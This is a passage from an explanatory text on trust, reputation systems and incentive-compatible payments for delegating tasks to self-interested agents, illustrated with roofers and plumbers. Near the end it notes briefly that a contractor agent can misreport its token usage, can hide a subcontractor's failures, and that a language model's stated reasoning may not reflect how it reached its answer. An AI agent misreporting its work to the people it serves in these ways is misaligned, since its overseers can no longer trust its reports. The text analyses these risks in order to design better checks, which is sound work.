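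Kerr and Cohen tested five models. Tran and Cohen's model uses only the buyer's own experience. The beta system and TRAVOS also use other buyers' reports. The version of the beta system in these tests did not filter or discount the reports, since nobody lied. Yu and Singh's model collects opinions from a network of neighbours and tracks uncertainty separately. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own earlier design, gives each seller a balance of trust units. Each sale locks up units according to its value. The seller gets them back with a bonus for honesty and loses them for cheating, and the market operator blocks any sale that the seller has too few units to cover.

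The sellers tried four attacks:

- *Proliferation.* The seller offers the same product under many names. If one honest rival makes one offer and he makes nine, a buyer who can't tell them apart chooses him nine times in ten. He delivers the goods.
- *Reputation lag.* He is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 while his reputation catches up, then abandons the name. A roofer could do the same by botching every roof in September, before the autumn rain.
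- *Re-entry.* He cheats from the first day, drops the name and opens another. He also advertises products that he couldn't supply.
- *Value imbalance.* He is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones, while keeping his ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum.

The figures below are the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A figure above 100 means the average attacker earned more than the average honest seller.

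| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| All except proliferation, at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

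Four of the five models work against random cheating, the usual test. Against the combined attack, cheats earn between about 3 and 68 times as much as honest sellers, even though Kerr and Cohen hadn't tuned the attacks. The cheats didn't need to know which model the buyers used, because a seller can run each attack under a separate name and loses nothing on the ones that fail.

Re-entry works so well partly because the false offers crowd out the honest ones. A buyer who picks one of the cheat's nine names loses his money, misses a chance to find a seller he could go back to, and learns only to avoid a name that is about to disappear. Reputation lag failed against the beta system and TRAVOS because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to the returning cheats.

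TRAVOS did worse than the plain beta system in every attack here. It gives witnesses' reports little weight until their past reports have proved accurate, which hurts its performance when all witnesses are honest. It also stops using other clients' warnings once a client has enough experience of its own. Protection against lying witnesses therefore has drawbacks for the client whether or not anyone lies.

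The simulation is harsh in some ways, since two thirds of the sellers cheat or manipulate the market, sellers can take new names freely, and buyers can't use a low or high price as a clue. Kerr and Cohen reply that more sellers will cheat if cheating is profitable, and that a defence against cheating should still work when many sellers cheat. In a contract net, the same tactics would mean bidding on every announcement under dozens of names, which would take an automated contractor very little effort.

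### Weighting by job value

Basic Trunits withstood value imbalance because it gives large jobs more weight. Jøsang and Ismail's value weights also make large jobs count for more in the beta estimate, but Kerr and Cohen tested the beta system without them, so its 126% result doesn't show how the weighted version would perform.

Return to the roofer with 20 honest repairs, and suppose that each was worth 100 and the roof he never started was worth 2,000. Weighted by value, the fraud counts as 20 failures:

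(20 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 0.50

Without weights, his estimate was 0.91. A client would now notice the drop. But he already has the 2,000, and a new account would also start at 0.50, so he can escape any further drop by opening one. A contractor who plans to retire after the big job doesn't care about his estimate. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and consider it extremely difficult to combat.

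Weighting also gives a false report more influence. If a friend of Gray's falsely claims that Gray did a perfect job on a roof worth 2,000, that one report counts as 20.

Basic Trunits acts earlier, since a seller without enough units can't make the large sale. But new sellers need some units to start with, so a cheat can spend those and return under a new name to collect more. An honest seller whose business stays the same size also gradually earns more units than he needs, and can then cheat with the surplus without losing any legitimate sales.

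### Making identities costly

Most of these defences fail because contractors can freely change their names. One remedy is to start newcomers lower. If the client adds one imaginary success and four imaginary failures to each record, instead of one of each, a newcomer starts at 0.20 and Gray, with his 4 successes and 6 failures, has 5/15, or 0.33. Changing his name would now lower his score, and only contractors who fail more than four times in five would still gain from it. But this hurts honest newcomers, who need three successes in a row to reach 0.50 and may struggle to get even one job.

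Friedman and Resnick studied this problem, which they called "cheap pseudonyms". They argued that where anyone can get a new name for free, keeping established members honest requires some distrust of newcomers. They considered charging for names or giving each person one name that can't be replaced.

A fee works if it is at least as large as what a contractor can steal under one name. Suppose a new roofer can only get jobs worth up to 100. A fee of 100 then removes the gain from cheating on the first job and disappearing. For a roofer who stays for 200 jobs, the fee comes to 0.50 per job. If newcomers can bid for roofs worth 2,000, the fee has to be 20 times as high, and many honest roofers couldn't afford it. If early jobs are kept small, a modest fee is therefore enough, at least until the contractor has earned access to larger ones.

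The fee also makes false witnesses more expensive. At 100 per name, Gray's 20 accounts would cost him 2,000, more than he could hope to earn from a few small repairs. But the fee doesn't stop real friends who already have accounts from lying for him, so a client may also want to pay witnesses in a way that rewards telling the truth. The next section covers such payments.

It is harder to limit software agents to one permanent name each than it is to limit people. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will. This applies to witnesses as much as to contractors, and one company could run thousands of both. A record attached to the company would survive the deletion of an agent, but somebody would have to check who owns each agent, and a dishonest owner could still register a new company.

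## Payments that make honest reports worthwhile

Filters and fees make lies less effective or more expensive. A client can also try to remove the reason for lying by choosing payments under which nobody earns more from a false report than from a true one. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design, and they assume that people will lie whenever it pays.

A good rule should meet three conditions, the first two of which carry over from contracts for hidden effort. Incentive compatibility now means that an honest report pays at least as well as any false one. Individual rationality means that an honest contractor doesn't expect to lose by taking part. Efficiency means that the task goes to the contractor with the largest expected surplus, which is the expected value of its work minus its cost.

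### Why a rule that works for costs fails for reliability

If every contractor is certain to succeed, a second-price auction meets all three conditions. The client hires the lowest bidder but pays it the second-lowest bid. Suppose a repair would cost contractor A 20 and contractor B 10. If both bid their true costs, B wins and receives 20. Bidding 15 would not increase B's payment, because its bid affects only whether it wins, and bidding 25 would lose it the job. If A bid 5, it would receive 10 for a job that costs it 20. In TRACONET, by contrast, the winner's own bid helped to set the price, so a contractor could gain by exaggerating its costs.

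Now suppose that contractors can fail, and that the repair is worth 100 if it succeeds:

| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 |

The client should hire A, but it has to learn these costs and chances from the contractors. The obvious extension of the second-price auction asks for both, hires the contractor with the highest claimed surplus, and pays it

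claimed chance of success × 100 − surplus available without the winner

If both are honest, A receives 90 − 40 = 50 and gains 30 after its costs. But B can claim it is certain to succeed. Its claimed surplus is then 90, so it beats A and receives 100 − 70 = 30, whether or not the roof leaks. B gains 20 by lying, and the client expects to gain 20 instead of 40.

A contractor that understates its costs still has to bear them. If it overstates its chance of success, the client bears the extra failures.

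### Paying for what happens

*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 2002) solves this by basing the payment on the actual result instead of the claimed chance of success. The client still hires the contractor with the highest claimed surplus. The winner receives 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in both cases the surplus available without it is subtracted. If the total is negative, the winner pays the client.

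| Winner | Deduction | After success | After failure | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 40 | receives 60 | pays 40 | 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 − 20 = 30 |
| B, claiming certainty | 70 | receives 30 | pays 70 | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 70 − 10 = −30 |

Honest A expects to gain 30, as before, but B now expects to lose 30 by claiming certainty. For any winner,

expected gain = its own true surplus − surplus available without it

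A contractor's own claims don't appear in this formula. They affect only whether it wins the job, and it wants to win only if its true surplus exceeds the best surplus its rivals have claimed. If it exaggerates its ability, the only extra jobs it can win are ones on which it expects to make a loss. If it understates its ability, it may miss jobs on which it would gain. The same argument covers lies about cost, and it holds whatever the other contractors report.

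The client gets 40 whether A succeeds or fails. If A succeeds, the client has a repair worth 100 and pays A 60. If A fails, the client collects 40 from A. So the client can't lose on a single task, and the winner bears all the risk. Kraus's client also kept a fixed amount and left the rest to the contractor, but here the rival's bid determines that amount. Porter and colleagues add that their results still hold if contractors can fail on purpose to save the cost of trying, since the winner receives the whole benefit of its work.

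### Tasks that depend on each other

The same rule works for several tasks if the value of each does not depend on the others. When tasks are linked, the client may have to pay more than the work is worth.

For example, a landlord needs a carpenter to replace the rafters and a roofer to lay the slates. Only one of each is available, and both are sure to succeed, at costs of 20 and 10. The finished roof is worth 100, but either half alone is worth nothing. Without the carpenter there would be no surplus, so he receives the roof's full value minus the roofer's cost, which is 90. By the same reasoning, the roofer receives 80. The landlord pays 170 in total for a roof worth 100.

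Porter and colleagues prove that with at least two contractors and two tasks whose values are linked, no payment rule can guarantee honest reports, willing contractors, an efficient award and no loss for the client all at once. They prove the same for tasks that have to be done in order, such as putting up rafters and then laying slates.

The case for honesty is also weaker when tasks must be done in order, because the roofer's chance of finishing depends on whether the carpenter is as reliable as he claims. Porter and colleagues adapt the payments so that honesty is the roofer's best choice if the carpenter is honest too, though honesty may not be his best choice if the carpenter lies.

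### When several agents judge a contractor

Even an honest contractor can be wrong about its own ability. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, give the example of PoorRender, a company that produces images for films. It reports a high chance of success because it thinks its images are good enough, but the film studio disagrees. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore have every agent report its opinion of every contractor, and combine these opinions into a trust estimate, for example by averaging them.

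This creates what economists call interdependent valuations, because the expected value of hiring one contractor now depends on what other agents know and report. In their example, two contractors can do a task at no cost. Call them C and D, and let the task be worth 100:

| Opinion held by | About C | About D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

D should get the task. But suppose the client uses Porter and colleagues' payments with these averages, and leaves out C's opinions when it calculates C's deduction. C can then report that D never succeeds, which lowers D's average to 0.3, so C wins with an expected value of 70. C's deduction is only 60, because the only opinion left in the calculation is D's opinion of itself. C therefore gains 10, whereas it would have gained nothing by reporting honestly.

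To remove this temptation, Ramchurn and colleagues pay the losing contractors as well as the winner:

- The winner receives the value of the task if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, minus a fixed deduction.
- Each loser receives the same amount minus the winner's reported cost, also with a fixed deduction.

An agent's reports don't affect its own deduction, so every agent's income, after the winner has paid its costs, rises and falls with the total surplus. If C knows that D is the better contractor, C now wants D to win, because the larger surplus raises C's income too.

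Ramchurn and colleagues choose a deduction of 60 for a version of the example in which every opinion is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Each contractor then receives 40 if the task succeeds and pays 60 if it fails, whoever did the work. Each expects to break even if the chance of success is 60% and to gain 20 if it is 80%.

#### What the proof assumes

Ramchurn and colleagues prove that honesty is the best choice whatever the others report, but only if each agent treats the others' opinions as true when it estimates a contractor's chance of success. If C suspects D of lying, honesty is C's best choice only when everyone else is honest.

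The proof also covers only a single round. In repeated rounds, an agent might accept losses early, by bidding low or spreading damaging reports about a rival, and recover them once it dominates the market. The proof further assumes that agents care only about their average income, which is a strong assumption when a contractor may have to pay for someone else's failure.

#### What the client pays

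Paying the losers can be expensive. If some contractors may put the chance of success as low as 0.3, the deduction has to drop to 30 so that nobody expects to lose money by taking part. Both contractors then receive 70 after a success and pay 30 after a failure. With an 80% chance of success, the client expects to pay 100 in total for work with an expected value of 80.

Ramchurn and colleagues reduce this cost by basing each agent's deduction on the other agents' reports. They calculate the surplus available without the agent as if that agent had given the least favourable opinions possible. If both contractors hold opinions of 0.8, this raises the deduction from 30 to 55 and halves the client's expected payments to 50. A larger deduction would reduce payments further, but contractors with a low chance of success may then refuse to take part.

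### Finding the best award

With one task, the client only has to compare the bidders' expected surpluses. Ramchurn and colleagues also cover markets in which many clients request combinations of tasks, and there the best award is much harder to find.

They show that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed award reaches a given surplus, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an award quickly when the problem is large. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all the others, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. No fast method can even guarantee an award reasonably close to the best one in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

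Trust increases the number of assignments to consider, because the expected value depends on which contractors get the work. In an ordinary exchange, a client doesn't care who does each task. If 15 contractors can each do any of five tasks, there are 15⁵, or 759,375, ways to assign one client's tasks. For 20 such clients, Ramchurn and colleagues count about 15 million options.

Their test problems were smaller, because agents bid on only some combinations. With 20 clients and 15 contractors, a commercial solver needed at most:

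| Tasks | Running time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 3 days |

Going from eight tasks to ten made the calculation about 100 times slower, so a computer 100 times faster could handle only about two more tasks in the same time. The client also has to solve further versions of the problem to calculate the payments. A contract net that awards tasks one at a time avoids most of this work but can produce poor overall matches, like the one Davis and Smith described between two clients and two bidders.

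#### Does it choose better contractors?

The experiments by Ramchurn and colleagues measure only running time. The earlier paper *Trust-Based Mechanism Design* (Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2004) compared its mechanism with others in repeated simulations. It reports that the mechanism eventually always chose the most successful and cheapest agents, and that it allocated tasks better than comparable models when reports were biased.

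That comparison is weak evidence for the later mechanism, which uses different payments. Ramchurn and colleagues acknowledge that the 2004 version gave agents strong incentives to overstate their chances of success, because payments didn't depend on whether the task succeeded. A simulation with biased reports can show that a mechanism tolerates a certain kind of error, but agents that look for the most profitable lie may find one the simulation didn't include.

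### Paying witnesses

Ramchurn and colleagues tie a witness's income to the result of the next job. A reputation service that only collects ratings can't do that, and it may never learn whether a rating was true. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) describes payments for this case, based on comparing each report with another customer's report on the same contractor.

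In their example, Alice hires a plumber called Bob. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%, and Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob is good. If he does good work for her, she puts the chance that he would satisfy another customer at 87%. If he does bad work, she puts it at 39%. Her own experience therefore helps her predict what other customers will report, and the payments make use of this.

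The service pays Alice only if her report matches the other customer's. It pays $1.54 for a matching good report and $2.62 for a matching bad one. If the other customer is honest, she expects:

| Alice's experience | If she reports good work | If she reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad work | 0.39 × 1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × 2.62 = $1.60 |

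Either way, honesty earns her $1 more than lying. Bad reports pay more because they are less likely to find a match.

One dollar would not outweigh a large bribe. If Bob offers Alice $50 for praise, the service has to make both payments at least 50 times as large, and it then pays about $70 on average for an honest report. A service that doesn't know the size of the bribe has to guess how much to pay.

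#### When everyone gives the same report

These payments also reward customers for agreeing on a lie. Honest customers earn about $1.40 each on average, but each would earn $2.62 if everybody always reported bad work, or $1.54 if everybody always reported good work. A customer who alone switched to honest reporting would not gain, because her report would no longer match the others'.

Jurca and Faltings fix this by comparing each report with at least three others and paying for it if it matches all but one of them. With four customers, a positive report earns money if exactly two of the other three are positive, and a negative report earns money if exactly two of the other three are negative. Unanimous reports earn nothing. A customer who contradicts three identical reports receives a very small sum, enough to tempt somebody to break the agreement.

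Even good plumbers sometimes disappoint a customer, so four good reports out of four are a poor sign of honesty. With the numbers from the plumber example, Jurca and Faltings' formula gives payments of about $6.30 for a good report and $12.40 for a bad one. An honest customer receives one of these sums only about a quarter of the time, and the average cost of an honest report rises from $1.40 to about $1.80.

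The fix works against customers who all follow one simple plan, such as "always report good work", and don't share their earnings. If all the customers collude and can pay each other, no payment rule can make them honest, because they will choose whichever reports earn the most money. The same is true of one person who controls every account, so Gray's 20 false accounts would defeat the scheme if the service compared them only with each other.

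Jurca and Faltings also assume that the contractor offers the same quality to everyone. If Bob takes more care over Alice's pipes because she is rich, her experience is less useful for predicting what his other customers will report. In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2011) study markets where contractors can choose to cheat. They show that customers who keep returning to the market can have reason to be honest without being paid for reports, partly because they can build a reputation for honest reporting. A customer who buys only once has no such reputation to protect. Jurca and Faltings also derive an upper limit on the share of false reports.

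### Fines, disputed results and collusion

Porter and colleagues' payments expose the winner to large losses. In their example, a task is worth 210 and the winner succeeds nine times in ten. The winner gains 40 after a success and loses 170 after a failure, for an average gain of 19. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the fines may be very large, but say the client can scale the payments down if it can check the contractors' costs and actions afterwards.

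A fine is also useless if the client can't collect it. Suppose B claims it is certain to succeed, then disappears if the roof leaks. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5, so lying is profitable again. The client could ask for a deposit before the work starts. A deposit of just over 10 would deter B, but the client doesn't know B's true chance of success, so to be safe it has to ask for the full 70. Like a fee for new identities, this keeps out honest contractors who don't have the money.

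A client that disputes good work can now avoid paying and also collect a fine. In the example with A and B, the client owes A 60 after a success. If it falsely reports a failure, it keeps a repair worth 100 and collects 40, for a total of 140 instead of 40. Ramchurn and colleagues reply that a client wouldn't want to bankrupt a contractor it may need again. This helps if good contractors are scarce and the client has more work to give, but not if it needs only one repair. In their version for many clients, a separate centre handles the money, and a client's payment doesn't depend on how it reports its own task, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth about the result.

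If contractors can hide their failures, the rule gives them reason to report their chance of *appearing* to succeed, rather than their chance of succeeding. Suppose B's bad repairs always pass inspection. If B claims it is certain to succeed, every inspection will support the claim, so B receives 30 and gains 20 on each job, even though half the roofs leak.

The client can also gain by understating the value of the job. If it tells A and B that the repair is worth 50 instead of 100, their surpluses become 25 and 15, and A still wins. A now receives 35 after a success and pays 15 after a failure, so the client's expected gain rises from 40 to 60. Porter and colleagues' proof covers lies by contractors and takes the client's valuation as given. Ramchurn and colleagues' version for many clients also gives clients a reason to report their values honestly.

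Contractors can also gain by colluding. If B agrees not to bid, the surplus available without A falls from 40 to zero. A's expected gain rises from 30 to 70, and the client's falls to zero. A can give B up to 40 and be no worse off than before. If a third bidder with a surplus of 35 bid honestly, the client would still get 35, and A and B would have 35 less to share, unless they brought the third bidder into the agreement too.

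## Monitoring, withdrawal and subcontracting after the award

Even a well-chosen and well-paid contractor can run into trouble after starting work. Smith's interim reports and termination messages already let a client follow the work and cancel it, but checks cost money, and cancelling can leave the client with an unfinished job. The contractor may also want to withdraw, or may subcontract the job to an agent the client doesn't know.

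### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the landlord can pay a surveyor 3 to look at a roof halfway through the repair. The surveyor notices half of all serious faults. Each one he finds saves her 50, because she can bring in another roofer before winter. The check is worth paying for if

chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × saving > cost of the check

If a roofer's work goes wrong one time in five, the left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5, so she should hire the surveyor. If it goes wrong one time in twenty, the left side is 1.25, so she should not. The two sides are equal at a failure rate of 12%. If the surveyor also condemns 5% of sound roofs, and each false alarm costs her 30, the break-even rate rises to about 17%. She can therefore use her trust estimate to decide how closely to watch a roofer as well as whether to hire him.

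This calculation assumes that the roofer works the same way whether or not anyone looks. If he doesn't, a check can also replace part of his pay. The homeowner who could not see her roofer's effort left him a profit of 13.75, so an inspection that always detects quick work is worth up to 13.75 to her. She can also inspect only some of the jobs. Suppose she offers 20, inspects three jobs in four at random, and pays nothing if she finds quick work. Quick work then earns the roofer 0.25 × 20 − 5 = 0, the same as careful work. If an inspection costs 10, she spends an average of 7.50 per job. She has to keep inspecting even if she never catches him, since he works carefully only because she might look.

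Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the client decide for each job whether to monitor. Monitoring reveals how much effort the contractor made, so the client can pay for effort directly and learn how well the contractor performs at each level of effort. To value that knowledge, the client imagines one more success and one more failure, and calculates its expected gain from the next job under each new trust estimate. The value of monitoring is the larger of these two figures minus the current expected gain. If monitoring costs more than that, the client doesn't monitor.

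For a job worth 100 at a fixed price, another success would raise the estimated reliability of a roofer with eight successes in ten from 0.75 to 0.77, so monitoring him is worth about 2. A newcomer's would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, so monitoring him is worth about 17.

The rule probably overstates the value of monitoring, because it takes the better of the two imagined results and ignores how likely it is. The newcomer's estimate is as likely to fall to 0.33 as to rise to 0.67. The landlord gains only if the result changes whom she hires. If she could otherwise hire a roofer with an estimate of 0.60 at the same price, she would keep the newcomer after a success and switch after a failure. Her average chance of a dry roof next time would then be 0.63 instead of 0.60, a gain of about 3 on that job, and she would gain more if she had further roofs to repair.

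Burnett and colleagues simulated a society whose members change quickly, so few agents have long records. They report that combining trust with controls such as monitoring can sometimes help, even when the controls are costly.

### Stopping the work and awarding it again

When a check finds trouble, the client should compare what it can still expect from each option. Money already spent is gone either way. Suppose the surveyor puts the chance of a dry roof at 0.4, and the landlord still owes her roofer 10. A replacement with a trust estimate of 0.9 asks 45 for the rest of the work:

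keep the roofer: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

replace him: 0.9 × 100 − 45 = 45

She should replace him, unless he is entitled to compensation. If cancelling costs her 20, replacing him is worth only 25, so she should let him finish. The clients in the 2005 experiment with progress reports withdrew a task according to a fixed count of hits, without making this comparison.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Google DeepMind published in February 2026, proposes that the response to a failure should depend on whether the damage can be undone. A client could automatically re-award the job of drafting an email, but a failure in an important and irreversible step, such as a large payment, should stop the work or bring in a human. The contract could name a backup contractor in advance. A contractor that defaults might have to pay the difference in price, so if Ames abandons a job he bid 20 for and Bell takes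 it for 45, Ames owes 25. Contractors would also save their work regularly so that a replacement could continue from the last saved point.

Re-awarding can also leave a task passing back and forth between two barely adequate contractors, or one failure may set off a series of re-awards that overloads the market. The proposed remedies are waiting periods before new bids and higher fees for frequent re-awards. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not establish how long the waiting periods or how high the fees should be.

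### Leaving for a penalty

Contractors also find better work after accepting a job. In Smith's network, a client could cancel a half-finished job without owing the contractor anything, because wasted effort was not a loss to a cooperative node, as it is to a self-interested contractor. The usual solution is a binding contract, but this forces both sides to complete deals that no longer make sense.

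The client and contractor could write exceptions into the contract, such as "the roofer may leave if he is offered a job worth over 50". Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three objections to this. The parties may not know what could happen, the combinations of events quickly become too many to manage, and sometimes only one party can see whether an event has occurred, which gives that party a reason to lie.

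Their alternative, levelled commitment, sets a penalty for each party. Either party may withdraw at any time and for any reason by paying its penalty to the other, without having to prove that some event justified it. The commitment ranges from none, when the penalty is zero, to nearly binding, when it is high.

Suppose a contractor would earn 20 by staying and 35 elsewhere, and pays a penalty of 10 to leave. It gains

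35 − 10 − 20 = 5

If the contractor withdraws for a new job worth 15 more to it and pays the client a penalty of 10, it gains 5. The client loses 12 by the withdrawal and receives 10, so it is 2 worse off, and together they gain 3. The penalty doesn't affect this total because it only moves money between them.

The contractor would leave even if the client lost 20. The contractor would still gain 5, but the client would be 10 worse off, so together they would lose 5. A penalty equal to the client's loss would prevent this, but the client may not know that loss when it signs the contract, and has reason to exaggerate it.

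Levelled commitment also saves work before the award. With a penalty clause, one of Sandholm's dispatch centres could bid on a rough estimate, do the careful calculation only if it won, and pay the penalty to withdraw if the deliveries would lose money. A client could offer one task to several contractors at once and pay to withdraw from all but one.

#### Waiting for the other side to leave

A party that wants to leave the contract may do better by waiting. If the other side leaves first, the party that waited is released, pays nothing and collects a penalty.

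Take the same contractor, and suppose there is a 30% chance that the client will leave and pay a penalty of 10. Leaving now gives the contractor 35 − 10 = 25. If it waits, it expects

0.3 × (35 + 10) + 0.7 × 20 = 27.5

so it waits. If the client then stays, the contractor is stuck with 20, and the joint gain of 3 is lost. The client may be waiting for the same reason, and the contract can survive even though both would rather pay and go.

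Sandholm and Lesser work out when a contractor should leave if it has to decide first and the client decides second. (Their paper uses "contractor" for the client and "contractee" for the contractor.) With *p* as the chance that the client will leave, the contractor should leave if

outside offer > price + (own penalty + *p* × client's penalty) / (1 − *p*)

With the figures above, the outside offer has to exceed 38.6. A contractor that ignored the client's choice would leave for anything over 30.

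Sandholm and Lesser prove that this waiting doesn't cancel the benefit of being able to leave. In their main example, the client may later find someone to do the task for a price between 0 and 100, and the contractor may find other work paying between 0 and 110, with all amounts in each range equally likely. On average, the client would pay 50 by waiting for these offers and the contractor would earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

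They can still agree on a price of 52.5 with penalties of 30 for the client and 20 for the contractor. The client will leave if it finds a price below 22.5. The contractor will leave for an offer above 87, although without strategic waiting the threshold would be 72.5.

| | Without a contract | With levelled commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Client's expected cost | 50 | 45.8 |
| Contractor's expected income | 55 | 61.7 |

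Sandholm and Lesser also show that, under fairly mild conditions on the outside offers, any binding contract can be replaced by a levelled one that both parties prefer. Their earlier paper, *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, reached the same general conclusion by formal analysis.

These proofs apply to parties that care only about average income and know how likely each outside offer is. A client that misjudges the contractor's prospects can set the penalties badly. The client must also be able to collect them, as with the fines for failed work.

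When a contractor pays to withdraw from a contract, the client should record this separately from a failure. A roofer who paid to leave for a better job may be excellent at roofing, but a landlord may not want him for a repair that has to be finished before a storm.

### How subcontracting weakens a trust estimate

A contractor that is allowed to withdraw can accept a job before finding other agents to help. The client then awards the task to one agent, while others do much of the work.

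Suppose a job passes through three independent steps, each done by a different agent that succeeds with probability 0.9. The whole job succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

With ten such steps, the probability that all succeed is 0.35. Checks along the way help a great deal. If each client always notices a failure in time and has the step repeated once, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and all three with probability 0.97.

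It also matters whether the agents fail independently. If all three ran on the same language model and failed on exactly the same jobs, the chain would succeed 90% of the time, but repeating a failed step with the same model would not help.

Subcontracting also makes the client's records harder to interpret. Dunn has 18 dry roofs and 2 leaks, for an estimate of 0.86. He gets busy and passes five of the landlord's jobs to Gray, and three of them leak. The landlord knows only that she hired Dunn, so his estimate falls to 0.78. Gray's record doesn't change, and another landlord may hire him the next day.

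Whether she has blamed the wrong roofer depends on what she wants to predict. Her lower estimate of Dunn is a fair forecast of what she gets by hiring him if he keeps using Gray, but it is too low if he goes back to doing the work himself. A poor roofer with an excellent subcontractor will have a good record, which will mislead her once the subcontractor leaves.

According to Afanador, Baptista and Oren, much research on trust among agents doesn't account for the possibility that the chosen agent may pass the task on. Burnett and Oren did consider it in *Sub-delegation and Trust*, a short paper in the proceedings of the autonomous agents conference *AAMAS 2012* (IFAAMAS). They explored several strategies for raising or lowering the trust values of agents at different positions in a delegation chain.

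An agent's position alone doesn't reveal who failed. The client can do somewhat better if it knows who took part and has an estimate for each of them. Suppose the landlord believes that Dunn's share of a job goes wrong 5% of the time and Gray's goes wrong 50% of the time. When a roof leaks, the chance that Gray was at fault is

0.5 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.95

and the chance that Dunn was is about 0.10. (They add up to more than 1 because both can be at fault.) She could record the leak as 0.95 of a failure for Gray and 0.10 for Dunn. The drawback is that an agent with a bad name gets most of the blame whenever the evidence is unclear, which makes its name worse. An inspection that finds the cause of the leak would avoid this.

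Chains also affect how a client should explore. The upper confidence bound, which gives a bonus to contractors with few jobs, is a multi-arm bandit algorithm. These algorithms usually treat each contractor's success rate as fixed, but a contractor that is still learning whom to subcontract to will improve over time. Oren (2023), in *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation*, examined several of them in a setting where any agent may pass a task on until one does it. Modified versions could outperform the standard ones in this setting.

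### A contract that a program can read

A client that wants to limit subcontracting, or spending, can say so when it awards the task. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, the paper in which Prakash tested inflated claims of quality, also adds a delegation contract to the LLM Delegate Protocol. The contract is a set of labelled fields attached to the task, so that software can read it. Prakash gives this example:

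| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Summarise the quarterly report |
| Success criteria | At most 300 words; include revenue figures |
| Safety constraint | No speculative projections |
| Budget | 6,000 tokens and $0.05 |
| Deadline | 18:00 UTC on 15 March 2026 |
| Failure policy | Reject a result that breaks the contract |
| Maximum delegation depth | 2 |

Delegation depth limits how many times the task may be passed on. Under one failure policy, if a result breaks the contract, the client records the violation but still accepts the result.

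If the contractor returns a summary after using 8,200 tokens and this exceeds the budget, the client's software reports a contract violation but keeps the summary. The client can accept it anyway or try a contractor that uses fewer tokens. Other failures also come with a category, which is more useful to a program than FIPA's plain *failure* message. The client should try again after a broken connection, but choose another contractor if the first one lacks the ability. Each result can also include a list of the agents that handled it and a note of whether anyone checked it, which would help the landlord find out about Gray.

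Prakash acknowledges that the protocol enforces little of this. The client runs the checks only after it receives the result, when the 2,200 extra tokens have already been used. The contractor can misreport how many tokens it used. A contractor whose software doesn't support contracts ignores them and does the task as usual. The success criteria are ordinary sentences, so the automatic check covers only the deadline and the budget. The software tracks the maximum depth but doesn't stop a contractor from exceeding it.

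The tests of the contract itself measure only its overhead. It adds 525 bytes to a message of 972 bytes, and checking a result takes less than a millionth of a second. The paper's other experiments compare ways of choosing a contractor, so they don't show whether clients that use contracts get better work.

### Proposals for long chains

*Intelligent AI Delegation* goes beyond two-party contracts to describe how large markets of agents might monitor work, assign blame and grant authority when nobody can watch the whole chain of delegation.

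#### Monitoring and liability

The paper sorts monitoring by five choices:

| Choice | Lighter monitoring | More intensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What to check | The final result | The steps, methods and resources used |
| How to observe | Infer progress from changes in shared files | Ask for reports or receive a live feed |
| Access to the contractor | Inputs and outputs only | Its reasoning, decisions and memory |
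| Private data | The contractor reveals everything | A cryptographic proof that hides the data |
| Subcontractors | Monitor only the direct contractor | Use signed reports on those further down |

More access doesn't always give the client better evidence, since what a language model writes about its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. A cryptographic proof can show that the contractor ran a particular program correctly on data the client never sees, but not that the program was the right one for the job.

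When work is subcontracted, the paper suggests that each agent monitor the one it hired. If A hires B and B hires C, then B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it. A checks B's own work and whether B has checked C's properly. If C's failure harms A, A claims from B, which remains liable for its subcontractor's work, and B claims from C.

This gives B a good reason to choose C carefully, but also a reason to hide C's mistakes, because an honest report would make B liable. The paper relies on a trusted third party to certify B's monitoring, which again raises the question of who checks the certifier. B's liability is also limited to what B can pay.

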